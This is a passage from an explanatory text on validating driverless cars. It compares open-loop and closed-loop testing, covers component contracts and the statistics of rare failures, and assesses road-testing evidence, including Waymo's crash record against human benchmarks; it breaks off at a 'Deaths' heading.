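Each stage can reveal failures that the earlier ones miss. At the crosswalk, the car needs about 34.2 m of the available 35 m to stop comfortably. If its computer takes a tenth of a second longer than the engineers assumed, the car travels another 1.2 m and stops too late. A software-in-the-loop test that ignores computing time would miss this. But the later stages are slower and more expensive, so engineers can test far fewer situations on a track than in software.

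### How often open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared open-loop and closed-loop testing. They generated 90 simulated scenes with different roads, weather and traffic to test three publicly available neural networks that steer a car from camera images. In the open-loop test, a network passed if its steering was wrong by less than 2.5° on average. In the closed-loop test, it steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a meter of the center of its lane. They chose 2.5° because a car with that steering error at 30 km/h drifts about a meter in 2.7 seconds.

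The open-loop and closed-loop tests gave different results in about 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenes for the three networks. In 150 of these 152 cases, the network passed the open-loop test and failed the closed-loop test. In one scene, the network's steering error was below 1° in every image, but the errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 m from the center of the lane.

These networks drove badly, so the percentages may not apply to better ones. They failed 83% of closed-loop runs, and still failed 77% of the runs in scenes where they had passed the open-loop test. Passing the open-loop test was therefore very little evidence that a network would pass in closed loop. Failing it was more informative, since 74 of the 76 open-loop failures also failed in closed loop.

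Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella repeated the study in *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) and added a small radio-controlled car. They found that open-loop and closed-loop tests agreed better when the open-loop test used images from just before the place where the car failed. This helps engineers diagnose a known failure, but they first need a closed-loop run to find where the car fails.

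Newer driving models plan a path from camera images, and developers compare them mainly on *NAVSIM* (2024). This benchmark gives a model one recorded moment and checks its four-second plan for collisions, progress and comfort. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested whether models that do well on NAVSIM can make an ordinary turn at a junction. On NAVSIM's turns, four leading models' plans succeeded in 86–95% of cases. When the same models drove through turns in three closed-loop simulators, they completed 9–68% of them, depending on the model and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed in 88–100% of cases.

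Traffic seldom caused the failed turns. In nine out of ten, the car hit no other vehicle; most often it left the road or failed to take the turn. Gao and colleagues selected turns that three models normally completed and rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. When the rotation was toward its weaker side, each model failed between a fifth and a third of these turns. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. They also corrected the direction of each plan in 71 failed turns, typically by less than 2°, and 36 of the turns then succeeded. The models could plan a turn from positions that a human driver had reached, but corrected too little when their own driving had left the car at a slightly wrong angle.

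Open-loop scores rank models better than they predict how often the models fail. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods' published NAVSIM scores with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with traffic that reacts. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the part of the NAVSIM score that measures collisions, it was only 0.45. The method with the best collision score came fifth in closed loop, probably because it drove too timidly and lost points for slowness. Eight methods are a small sample, and Bench2Drive's score mixes safety with progress. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between closed-loop scores and those from older open-loop tests, which measure only the distance from the human driver's path.

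A model can even score well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a model's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The model still knew its own speed and the shape of the road, but not where other cars were. Its score fell only from 93.7 to 91.1. It drove more cautiously, which avoids most trouble in a four-second test, but its performance fell much further in closed-loop tests.

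Training a model to improve its open-loop score can make its driving worse. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a model that had already learned from human driving. The training raised its open-loop score from 0.784 to 0.809, but in 90 short closed-loop events its success rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1% and collisions rose from 7.8% to 12.2%. The model tended to plan a speed about 0.7 m/s above its current one. This barely affected the open-loop score, but in closed loop the model replanned about every half second and kept adding speed. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on NAVSIM's data, closed-loop success rose slightly, so such training does not always do harm. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a similar case, in which longer training on recordings gave the lowest open-loop error in a family of models but added the most failures that were the car's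 fault.

Open-loop tests can also be too harsh. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often penalize valid alternatives, such as overtaking a parked van where the human driver waited.

The evidence shows clearly that a car's own movements change its later inputs and can make small errors grow, but it shows less about the reactions of other people. When *NAVSIM* replaced recorded traffic with simulated vehicles that reacted to the car, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores hardly changed. But those vehicles followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, and real drivers and pedestrians may react in more varied ways.

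### Certifying parts under contracts

Closed-loop tests are expensive. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20–30 minutes for one simulated scene, and a car has to cope with an enormous number of scenes. An alternative is to certify each part separately and prove that the parts are safe together. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part has a contract, which states what the part guarantees as long as certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. If part M₁ guarantees B under assumption A, and part M₂ guarantees G under assumption B, then the two together guarantee G under assumption A:

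⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨B⟩ and ⟨B⟩ M₂ ⟨G⟩ imply ⟨A⟩ M₁ + M₂ ⟨G⟩

Invented contracts for the crosswalk car might look like this:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The pedestrian is in plain view in daylight | It reports the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds |
| Planner | The detector reports a pedestrian | It orders hard braking within 0.1 seconds |
| Brakes | The planner orders hard braking and the road is dry | They slow the car by at least 5 m/s² |

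At 11.7 m/s, the car travels 4.7 m before it starts to brake and 13.7 m while braking. In daylight and on a dry road, it therefore stops for every pedestrian who comes into plain view at least 18.4 m ahead, whatever that person does next. Engineers can establish this without simulating millions of pedestrians, and a supplier who changes the brakes has to recheck only one contract.

This answers the claim that testing parts separately proves nothing, but only if the assumptions about the environment hold, and somebody still has to find out how often they do. Pedestrians, for example, sometimes step out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead. On ice, where the brakes might decelerate the car at only 1.5 m/s², it would need about 50 m to stop. To still stop within 18.4 m, it would have to recognize the ice and slow to about 6.9 m/s.

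Engineers may also leave an assumption unstated. The Mars Polar Lander's software was safe only if nothing except contact with the ground could trigger a working touchdown sensor. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's confirmation requests worked only while few cars sent them at once.

Contracts are even harder to write for learned parts. According to the National Academies, a learned part has only a set of training examples in place of the written specification that a conventional part has. Its guarantee is therefore statistical, such as "the detector is late in at most 1 of 1,000 crossings". Such guarantees can be combined without assuming that failures are independent. If the detector, planner and brakes each violate their contracts in at most 1 of 1,000 crossings, then at most 3 of 1,000 crossings involve a violation.

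An error rate applies only to inputs like those on which it was measured, and in closed loop the car's actions affect its later inputs. For one model that Gao and colleagues tested, plans made inside a junction strayed more than a meter from the human driver's path in 2–3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, but in 12% when the model drove itself. An error rate measured on recordings would therefore have been too low by a factor of four or more.

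Assumptions can also be circular. The car may rely on pedestrians not to step out just in front of it, while pedestrians rely on the car to stop. This reasoning is valid for safety properties if each side keeps its guarantee at every time step as long as the other has kept its own at all earlier steps, because then neither can be the first to break its guarantee. Two programs can satisfy this condition, but pedestrians have made no such guarantee. If people learn that driverless cars always brake, they may start to step out at shorter distances, and the car's assumption about them would no longer be true.

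Joint tests are therefore still necessary, but engineers can reduce their number and cost. For example, they can use open-loop tests to reject bad software early, since software that fails in open loop usually fails in closed loop too. Using open-loop tests to decide which closed-loop tests to skip is riskier. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as certain roads or weather, under which the two kinds of test would reliably agree, and found none that predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

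Another approach is to approximate the closed loop. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, generate views from positions near the human driver's path before the test begins, then give most weight to those closest to where the car's first plan would take it. Across 83 planners, the resulting score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop score, and needed a sixth as many interactions with the simulated environment as a full closed-loop test. In training, Zhu and colleagues updated the car's position and speed but kept the recorded camera images, which cut the computing time for each simulated drive from 17 seconds to 0.9. When they tested a model trained this way in the full loop, it succeeded in 95.2% of events, slightly more than a model trained in the full loop.

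## How rarity drives up the number of tests

Shortcuts like Zhu and colleagues' reduce the computation needed for each simulated drive, but the number of drives needed grows in proportion to how rare failures are. For a mature system, that increase far outweighs the saving.

If a system fails with probability p per run, N runs produce Np failures on average, so a failure is rare for a test budget of N runs when Np is below about 1. For example, if p is 1 in 10 million, a tester who makes 100,000 runs will almost certainly see no failures, but a fleet that meets the same situation a million times a day will fail about every ten days. *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation* (Rubino and Tuffin, 2009) sets no fixed threshold for "rare", but it puts many of the probabilities that matter between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰.

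Rarity is how infrequently a situation occurs, severity is how much harm it causes, and novelty depends on whether the developers prepared the system for it. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which matter most but probably would not appear in a record of a million tickets. A situation can also be common but new to the system. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

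A situation can also be rare without being a problem. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Each condition is ordinary, and a car that copes with the combination needs no special design work for it.

### When no run fails

Suppose an engineer makes N independent runs and none of them fails. If the failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean series is (1 − p)ᴺ. The engineer can rule out any p that would make a clean series unlikely, with 5% as the usual limit:

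(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996. Therefore:

N ≈ 3/p

It takes about 3 million clean runs to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million runs. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it in reverse. If none of n patients suffers a side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed the rule in 1975. For the truck that Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 times without a collision, the rule gives an upper limit of about 1 in 670 on the chance of a collision per run under their disturbance model.

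A single failure makes the demonstration longer. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general calculation, which finds the largest failure probability that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. Showing that the failure probability is below p takes about 4.7/p runs if there is one failure, and about 6.3/p if there are two. Systems that are safer than required often fail during the demonstration. If the requirement is at most one failure per million runs, a system twice as safe as that has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure. Even a system ten times as safe as required fails at least once in about a quarter of such series.

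The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If 3 million runs consist of 30,000 scenes, each repeated 100 times with trivial changes, they may support an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 10,000. A simulator can draw its disturbances independently, but cars on the road share software defects and often face the same unusual conditions at the same time. Koopman, Kane and Black give clock changes, blizzards and Halloween costumes as examples.

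This kind of inference also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Strigini (2025) noted in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Koopman (2025) warned in the same discussion that every software update may invalidate earlier experience. This is a serious problem when the target is strict. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) points out that showing a rate below one fatality per billion hours takes a multiple of a billion hours of testing. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. A thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would need almost three and a half years, and the developers could not change the software during that time.

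Some Bayesian statisticians object to basing decisions on the upper limit of the failure probability. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious figures in later calculations can backfire. For example, suppose system A has no failures in 1,000 runs and system B has 2,000 failures in a million runs. A's upper limit is 0.3% and B's is about 0.21%, so a buyer who compares upper limits picks B. But if the buyer considered every failure probability equally plausible beforehand, the best estimate for A is about 0.1%, half of B's rate. Bayesians recommend stating prior knowledge openly and using all of it. This is sound advice for a buyer, but the approach is harder to accept from a developer who wants approval and chooses the prior.

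### A bound that asks for too much

For a series without failures, Corso and colleagues quote Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact calculation:

Pr[P_fail ≥ p] ≤ 2e^(−2Np²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives N ≈ 1.84/p². For p = 10⁻⁶, that is 1.8 trillion runs, about 600,000 times as many as the exact calculation requires.

The inequality is so loose because it has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including the result of a coin toss scored as 0 or 1. A coin toss has a variance of 1/4, whereas the result of a run that fails once in a million times has a variance of about one millionth. Dietrich and colleagues therefore use an empirical Bernstein bound, which estimates the variance from the runs. When no run fails, this bound requires about 8.6/p runs.

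| Failure probability to rule out | Exact calculation | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 runs | 88 runs | 185 runs |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 runs | 8,600 runs | 1.8 million runs |
| 1 in a million | 3 million runs | 8.6 million runs | 1.8 trillion runs |

The exact calculation works only when every run counts equally. Importance sampling gives runs different weights, so Dietrich and colleagues need the Bernstein bound. There is no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for plain simulation, and an engineer who plans with it may give up on a feasible test.

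### Measuring the failure rate

A clean series gives only an upper limit. To estimate p itself, an engineer can divide the number of failures by the number of runs. The result of one run has a variance of p(1 − p), so the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN))

For a relative error of 10%, this means:

N = (1 − p)/(0.01p) ≈ 100/p

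Suppose a system fails with a small probability p on each run. To estimate p to within 10%, an engineer needs to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs, because a count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10. The estimate then falls within 10% of the true value about 68% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 384/p runs, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs.

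Running far too few tests gives misleading estimates, as Rubino and Tuffin explain. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 runs, the engineer sees no failures 99% of the time and gets an estimate of zero with an apparent error of zero. In the other 1% of cases, the estimate is at least 100 times too high.

In a toy system, a single disturbance, z, follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), and a run fails when z exceeds 5. The failure probability is then about 2.87 in 10 million.

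| A run fails when z exceeds | Failure probability | Average runs per failure | Runs to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 740 | 74,000 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million | 350 million |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 billion | 100 billion |

A computer can draw 350 million random numbers in seconds, but 350 million runs of a detailed simulator, at one minute each, would take about 660 years of computing. If engineers improve the system to tolerate disturbances up to 5 instead of 4, failures become 110 times rarer, so measuring the failure rate takes 110 times as many runs. Methods such as importance sampling can greatly reduce this number.

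### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that rare events cause a difficulty distinct from the curse of dimensionality, which is the rapid growth of a space as the number of variables rises. Testing ten values of one variable takes ten runs. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the 90 numbers in the crosswalk example would take 10⁹⁰ runs.

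The curse of rarity and the curse of dimensionality can occur separately. The error of plain random sampling depends on the failure probability p and the number of runs N, not on the number of variables. The toy system therefore needs 350 million runs even though it has only one variable, while a system with 90 variables that fails half the time needs only 100 runs.

Rarity also makes it harder for a system to learn. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps. They estimate the direction of each step, called the gradient, by averaging over a batch of examples. Liu and Feng consider a case in which only critical examples, such as crashes and near misses, carry useful information about safety. The ordinary examples push the weights in directions that cancel out on average but not exactly within any one batch, so they add noise to the estimate.

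Liu and Feng prove that if a fraction ρ of the examples is critical, including the ordinary ones multiplies the variance of the estimated gradient by at least 1/ρ. With ρ = 10⁻⁶, the typical error is at least a thousand times larger, and about 999 out of 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples contain no critical example. The proof assumes that critical and ordinary examples produce equally large gradients on average, which Liu and Feng consider plausible mainly at the start of training, when the weights are still random.

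Under the same assumption, rarity increases the data needed for learning more than the data needed for measurement. The useful part of the average gradient shrinks in proportion to ρ, while the noise stays about the same, so the number of examples needed for a given relative accuracy grows as 1/ρ². If developers could discard every ordinary example, the number they had to collect would grow only as 1/ρ, but they first have to recognize the critical ones. Selecting only drives that ended in crashes would not solve this, because the network also has to learn from near misses it handled well, and much of the drive before a crash may be uninformative.

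Rarity also makes false alarms a problem for software that warns of danger. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses data in which ordinary examples outnumber critical ones by more than 10,000 to 1. At 10,000 to 1, a detector that catches every critical case and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary ones gives 100 false alarms for each real one. Bai and colleagues first filter out obviously safe situations, then train a classifier on the rest, and finally refine it using only episodes that end in a critical event. In two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk, this worked better than the usual methods.

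The curse of rarity may not be a separate difficulty. For measuring a failure rate, it is an old sampling problem, and Rubino and Tuffin had already set out the 1/p formula under the heading of rare events. Learning adds the noise from ordinary examples, but the remedies that Bai and colleagues use also consist largely of choosing better examples. Liu and Feng call rarity completely different from dimensionality, yet elsewhere they include the high dimensionality of driving in their definition of the curse.

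Their better argument is that rarity and a large number of variables each get in the way of the usual solution to the other. Importance sampling deals with rarity, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most driverless-car tests that use it have covered only short scenes with few road users. Deep learning handles many variables well, but it needs examples to learn from, and rare events provide too few.

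### One large hazard or a thousand small ones

The number of runs needed to demonstrate a failure rate depends only on the total rate, but how fast developers can lower that rate depends on how many separate hazards contribute to it. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two imaginary cars, each of which meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise and the second has 100,000. After a billion miles of testing, the first car's developers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. The second car's developers have seen only 1% of the kinds, and fixing those reduces the rate to one surprise every 1.01 million miles.

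A simpler version compares a single hazard that causes a failure with probability 10⁻⁵ per mile with a thousand hazards at 10⁻⁸ each. Both cars start with one failure per 100,000 miles on average. Suppose the developers fix each hazard perfectly the first time it appears. A hazard with rate r is still there after M miles with probability e^(−rM):

| Miles tested | Chance that the single hazard remains | Share of the thousand hazards that remain |
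|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 0.005% | 99% |
| 10 million | practically zero | 90% |
| 100 million | practically zero | 37% |
| 1 billion | practically zero | 0.005% |

After a million miles, the developers of the car with a thousand hazards have made about ten repairs and removed 1% of the risk. New failures keep occurring at almost the same rate, so the developers can at least tell that the risk is spread across many hazards.

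Nobody has shown that risk on real roads has a heavy tail, meaning that a large total risk is spread over a great many rare events. Koopman's slide on the heavy tail had a question mark in its title, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) calls driving conditions only "potentially" heavy-tailed. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* supports the idea by counting combinations. It imagines a car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a new problem, and puts the number of possible problems at a trillion. Counting each group of six only once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to repair individually. A commenter replied that this "doesn't make them likely, just numerous", and that actual failures look more like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

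The commenter has a point, since a count of possible problems doesn't give a failure rate. A repair can also fix more than the hazard that prompted it. If every repair in the table fixed ten similar hazards, the developers would reach 37% after 10 million miles instead of 100 million. But repairs can fail. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, and suspects that bad behavior is hard to remove from systems in which a single network learns the whole driving task.

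Because repairs may never catch up with surprises, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) proposes that cars should also detect surprises, so that they can stay safe without a specific fix for each one. Koopman's later essay calls this a huge technical challenge, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in those situations.

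## What road testing can and cannot show

The most direct evidence of a driverless car's safety is its record on real roads. Testing in real traffic needs no disturbance model, so the results don't depend on how realistically pedestrians are simulated. But severe crashes are rare even among human drivers, so the record has to be very long. For more than thirty years, researchers have disagreed about whether any practical amount of operation can show that a critical system is safe enough.

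### The argument from aviation

By the early 1990s, aircraft makers were handing flight controls over to software. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner was one in a billion flying hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that testing could not demonstrate such a rate. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

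1. The failure rate has to be extremely low.
2. Engineers cannot calculate the rate from what they know about the design, so they have to observe the system in operation.
3. Demonstrating a rate by observation takes a failure-free period at least as long as the average time between failures that the engineers want to claim.
4. Nobody can run an unchanged system for that long before release.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. If all four premises hold, no test before release can show that the software meets the target.

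Many engineers at the time hoped redundancy would make observation unnecessary. Suppose three teams each write a flight-control program that fails once in 10,000 hours, and the aircraft follows the majority. If the programs fail independently, two of them fail in the same hour about 3 times in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to find the same problems hard. If 1 in 1,000 of each program's failures also affects a given other program, the rate is about 3 in 10 million hours, ten times higher. Ruling out that higher rate takes about ten million hours of testing. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers would have to measure the independence they were relying on, which is as hard as measuring the failure rate itself.

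Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a clean test should give someone who starts with no strong opinion. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it survives another s hours is:

t / (t + s)

After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is one half, and the chance of a billion hours without failure is about 1 in 114,000.

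### The miles a car would need

The target for cars is less strict. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used human drivers as the standard. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 mph, that is about one death per 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the rate allowed for airliners.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would need for three kinds of demonstration, all with 95% confidence:

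| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

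The figure of 275 million miles comes from the 3/p rule for tests without a failure. At the human fatality rate, a fleet would cause 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion.

Kalra and Paddock give two answers for a 20% improvement, 5 billion miles and 11 billion. Both come from one formula:

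n = λ(a + b)² / (H − λ)²

Here H is the human death rate, λ is the fleet's death rate, and n is the number of miles required. The constant a is 1.645, which limits the chance of approving a fleet no better than human drivers to 5%. The constant b depends on how often a fleet that really is 20% safer should pass. If b = 0, it passes only half the time and n is about 5 billion. Raising b to 0.842 increases its chance of passing to 80% and n to about 11 billion. With the same b, detecting a 5% improvement requires 215 billion miles.

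Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the human fatality rate is known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as simulation, and regulations that can change as evidence comes in.

### Counting less severe crashes

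For every death on US roads, there are about 70 reported injuries. If driverless cars had the same ratio, testers could infer the death rate from the number of injuries, and they could estimate it to within 20% in 125 million miles instead of 8.8 billion.

The ratio of injuries to deaths may not be the same for autonomous cars as for human drivers, because a computer makes different mistakes from a person. A car could prevent 80% of the injuries and deaths that human drivers cause, but have a new fault that kills one person every 50 million miles. A tester who counted only injuries would approve this car, because its injury rate would be 80% lower than the human rate. But its death rate would be 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate of 1.1.

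Data on less severe crashes are still useful, since a car with many injury crashes is unlikely to be safe, and engineers can use the data to find what to repair. But to estimate the death rate from the injury rate, testers need a reason beyond the injury count to believe that the car has no rare and unusually deadly faults.

### Using what engineers already know

Developers also have evidence from before road testing. For example, Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

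Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with road miles, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify the probability they assign to a rate between 1.0 and 1.1 deaths per billion miles. Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that we reached our design goal", and the method uses the least favorable prior consistent with that statement.

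Let p be the death rate to rule out, ε the lower rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ their confidence that they achieved it. The car then drives n miles without a death. The least favorable prior has two parts:

- It puts the whole probability θ on exactly ε. Of all the rates up to ε, this one makes a clean record least likely, so the record supports it least.
- It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Of all the unacceptable rates, this one is the hardest to tell apart from an acceptable rate.

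The probability that the car meets the requirement is then at least:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Suppose p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the design goal is a tenth of that. The number of clean miles that brings this probability to 95% depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before the road test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
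| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Good prior evidence can thus greatly reduce the driving required, but an engineer who starts at 50% confidence needs slightly more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, because the method assumes the worst case for anything the engineer has not specified. The last row shows the weakness of the approach. An engineer who is already 95% confident needs no road test, so the argument for safety depends on the reasons for that confidence instead of on miles driven.

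The method also works poorly after a single death. The least favorable prior then assigns the engineer's earlier confidence, θ, to a failure rate of zero. The death rules out that rate, so the earlier confidence has no effect on the result. When Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars in 2020, they also required the assessor to state the lowest believable failure rate.

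### Large fleets and changing software

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving 22 million miles a year. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024 and 271.3 million by June 2026, an average of almost 150 million a year over that period. That is just short of the 275 million total miles that once seemed unattainable. At the same pace, 8.8 billion miles would take about 60 years, or about six with a fleet ten times as large.

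Commercial fleets therefore weaken the claim that nobody can drive far enough to demonstrate safety, but they supply this evidence only after release, while passengers and other road users bear the risk. Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could show before release.

The software also changes as the miles accumulate, so miles driven before an update that changes how the car drives are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different system. Waymo's cars received 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, 2025 for the way they passed stopped school buses. The company began installing a correction on November 5 and finished on November 17, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The same release changed other behavior around school buses.

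If a software release stays in use for six weeks, Waymo's fleet covers about 17 million miles in that time at its recent pace. Human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so even a release that made the cars several times deadlier than human drivers would probably cause no deaths in six weeks. Injury crashes are more informative. At Waymo's average rate, the fleet has about 11 in six weeks, so a release that doubled the rate would usually stand out.

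Waymo combines the crashes from all its software releases because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a clear comparison. It also says that recent miles make up most of the total and that it evaluates each release separately before use. The combined data is a reasonable basis for judging how the service has affected road safety so far. It is weaker evidence about the current release, because a new release can introduce a dangerous fault even after years of improvement in the average.

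### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The figures run to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
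| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, so they cover only random variation in Waymo's crash counts.

The choice of human crash rate matters at least as much. Waymo calculates its rate from police reports and mileage data for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing human crashes per mile with the fleet's crashed vehicles per mile would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

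For injury crashes, Waymo also adds to the expected number an estimate of crashes that human drivers don't report to the police, about 32% of the total. Without this correction, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%.

The mileage data also do not allow an adjustment for the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so an autonomous car can have a lower crash rate than that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

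The largest differences are in crashes at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against 404 expected for human drivers, and in crashes with pedestrians, where it had 7 against 93. The difference was smaller in rear-end crashes, where it had 88 against 169. The balance between mild and severe crashes has also shifted, as critics of counting injuries warned it might, but here the shift favors the driverless car. About 1 in 18 of the injury crashes expected for human drivers is serious, compared with 1 in 61 of Waymo's.

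### A check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the reports that operators of driverless cars must send to the regulator, which include many trivial bumps. They read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept only the 22% of 736 incidents for which their answer was "yes" or "maybe". This method avoids estimating how many crashes human drivers conceal, but it depends on the researchers' judgment.

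Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60–75%. Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own later figure.

Almost half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt, which explains part of the difference in injuries. Teoh and colleagues regard this as a statistical bias, but also as a possible public benefit if the service does not add traffic.

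Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts the difference at 4%. Waymo had two crashes there in just over half a million miles, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 87% lower than that of human drivers to almost four times as high. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo's own comparison with human drivers showed 84% fewer injury crashes.

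In the San Francisco urban area, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles among human drivers, whereas Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and much of the rest of the gap probably comes from giving more weight to the dense streets where its taxis work. Waymo's cars had about 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco using the institute's rates and 90% fewer using Waymo's. Both methods show a large advantage, but its size depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with.

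Neither study is fully independent of Waymo, because both use the company's own count of its miles. Other operators of driverless cars publish little or no mileage data, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for them.

### Deaths

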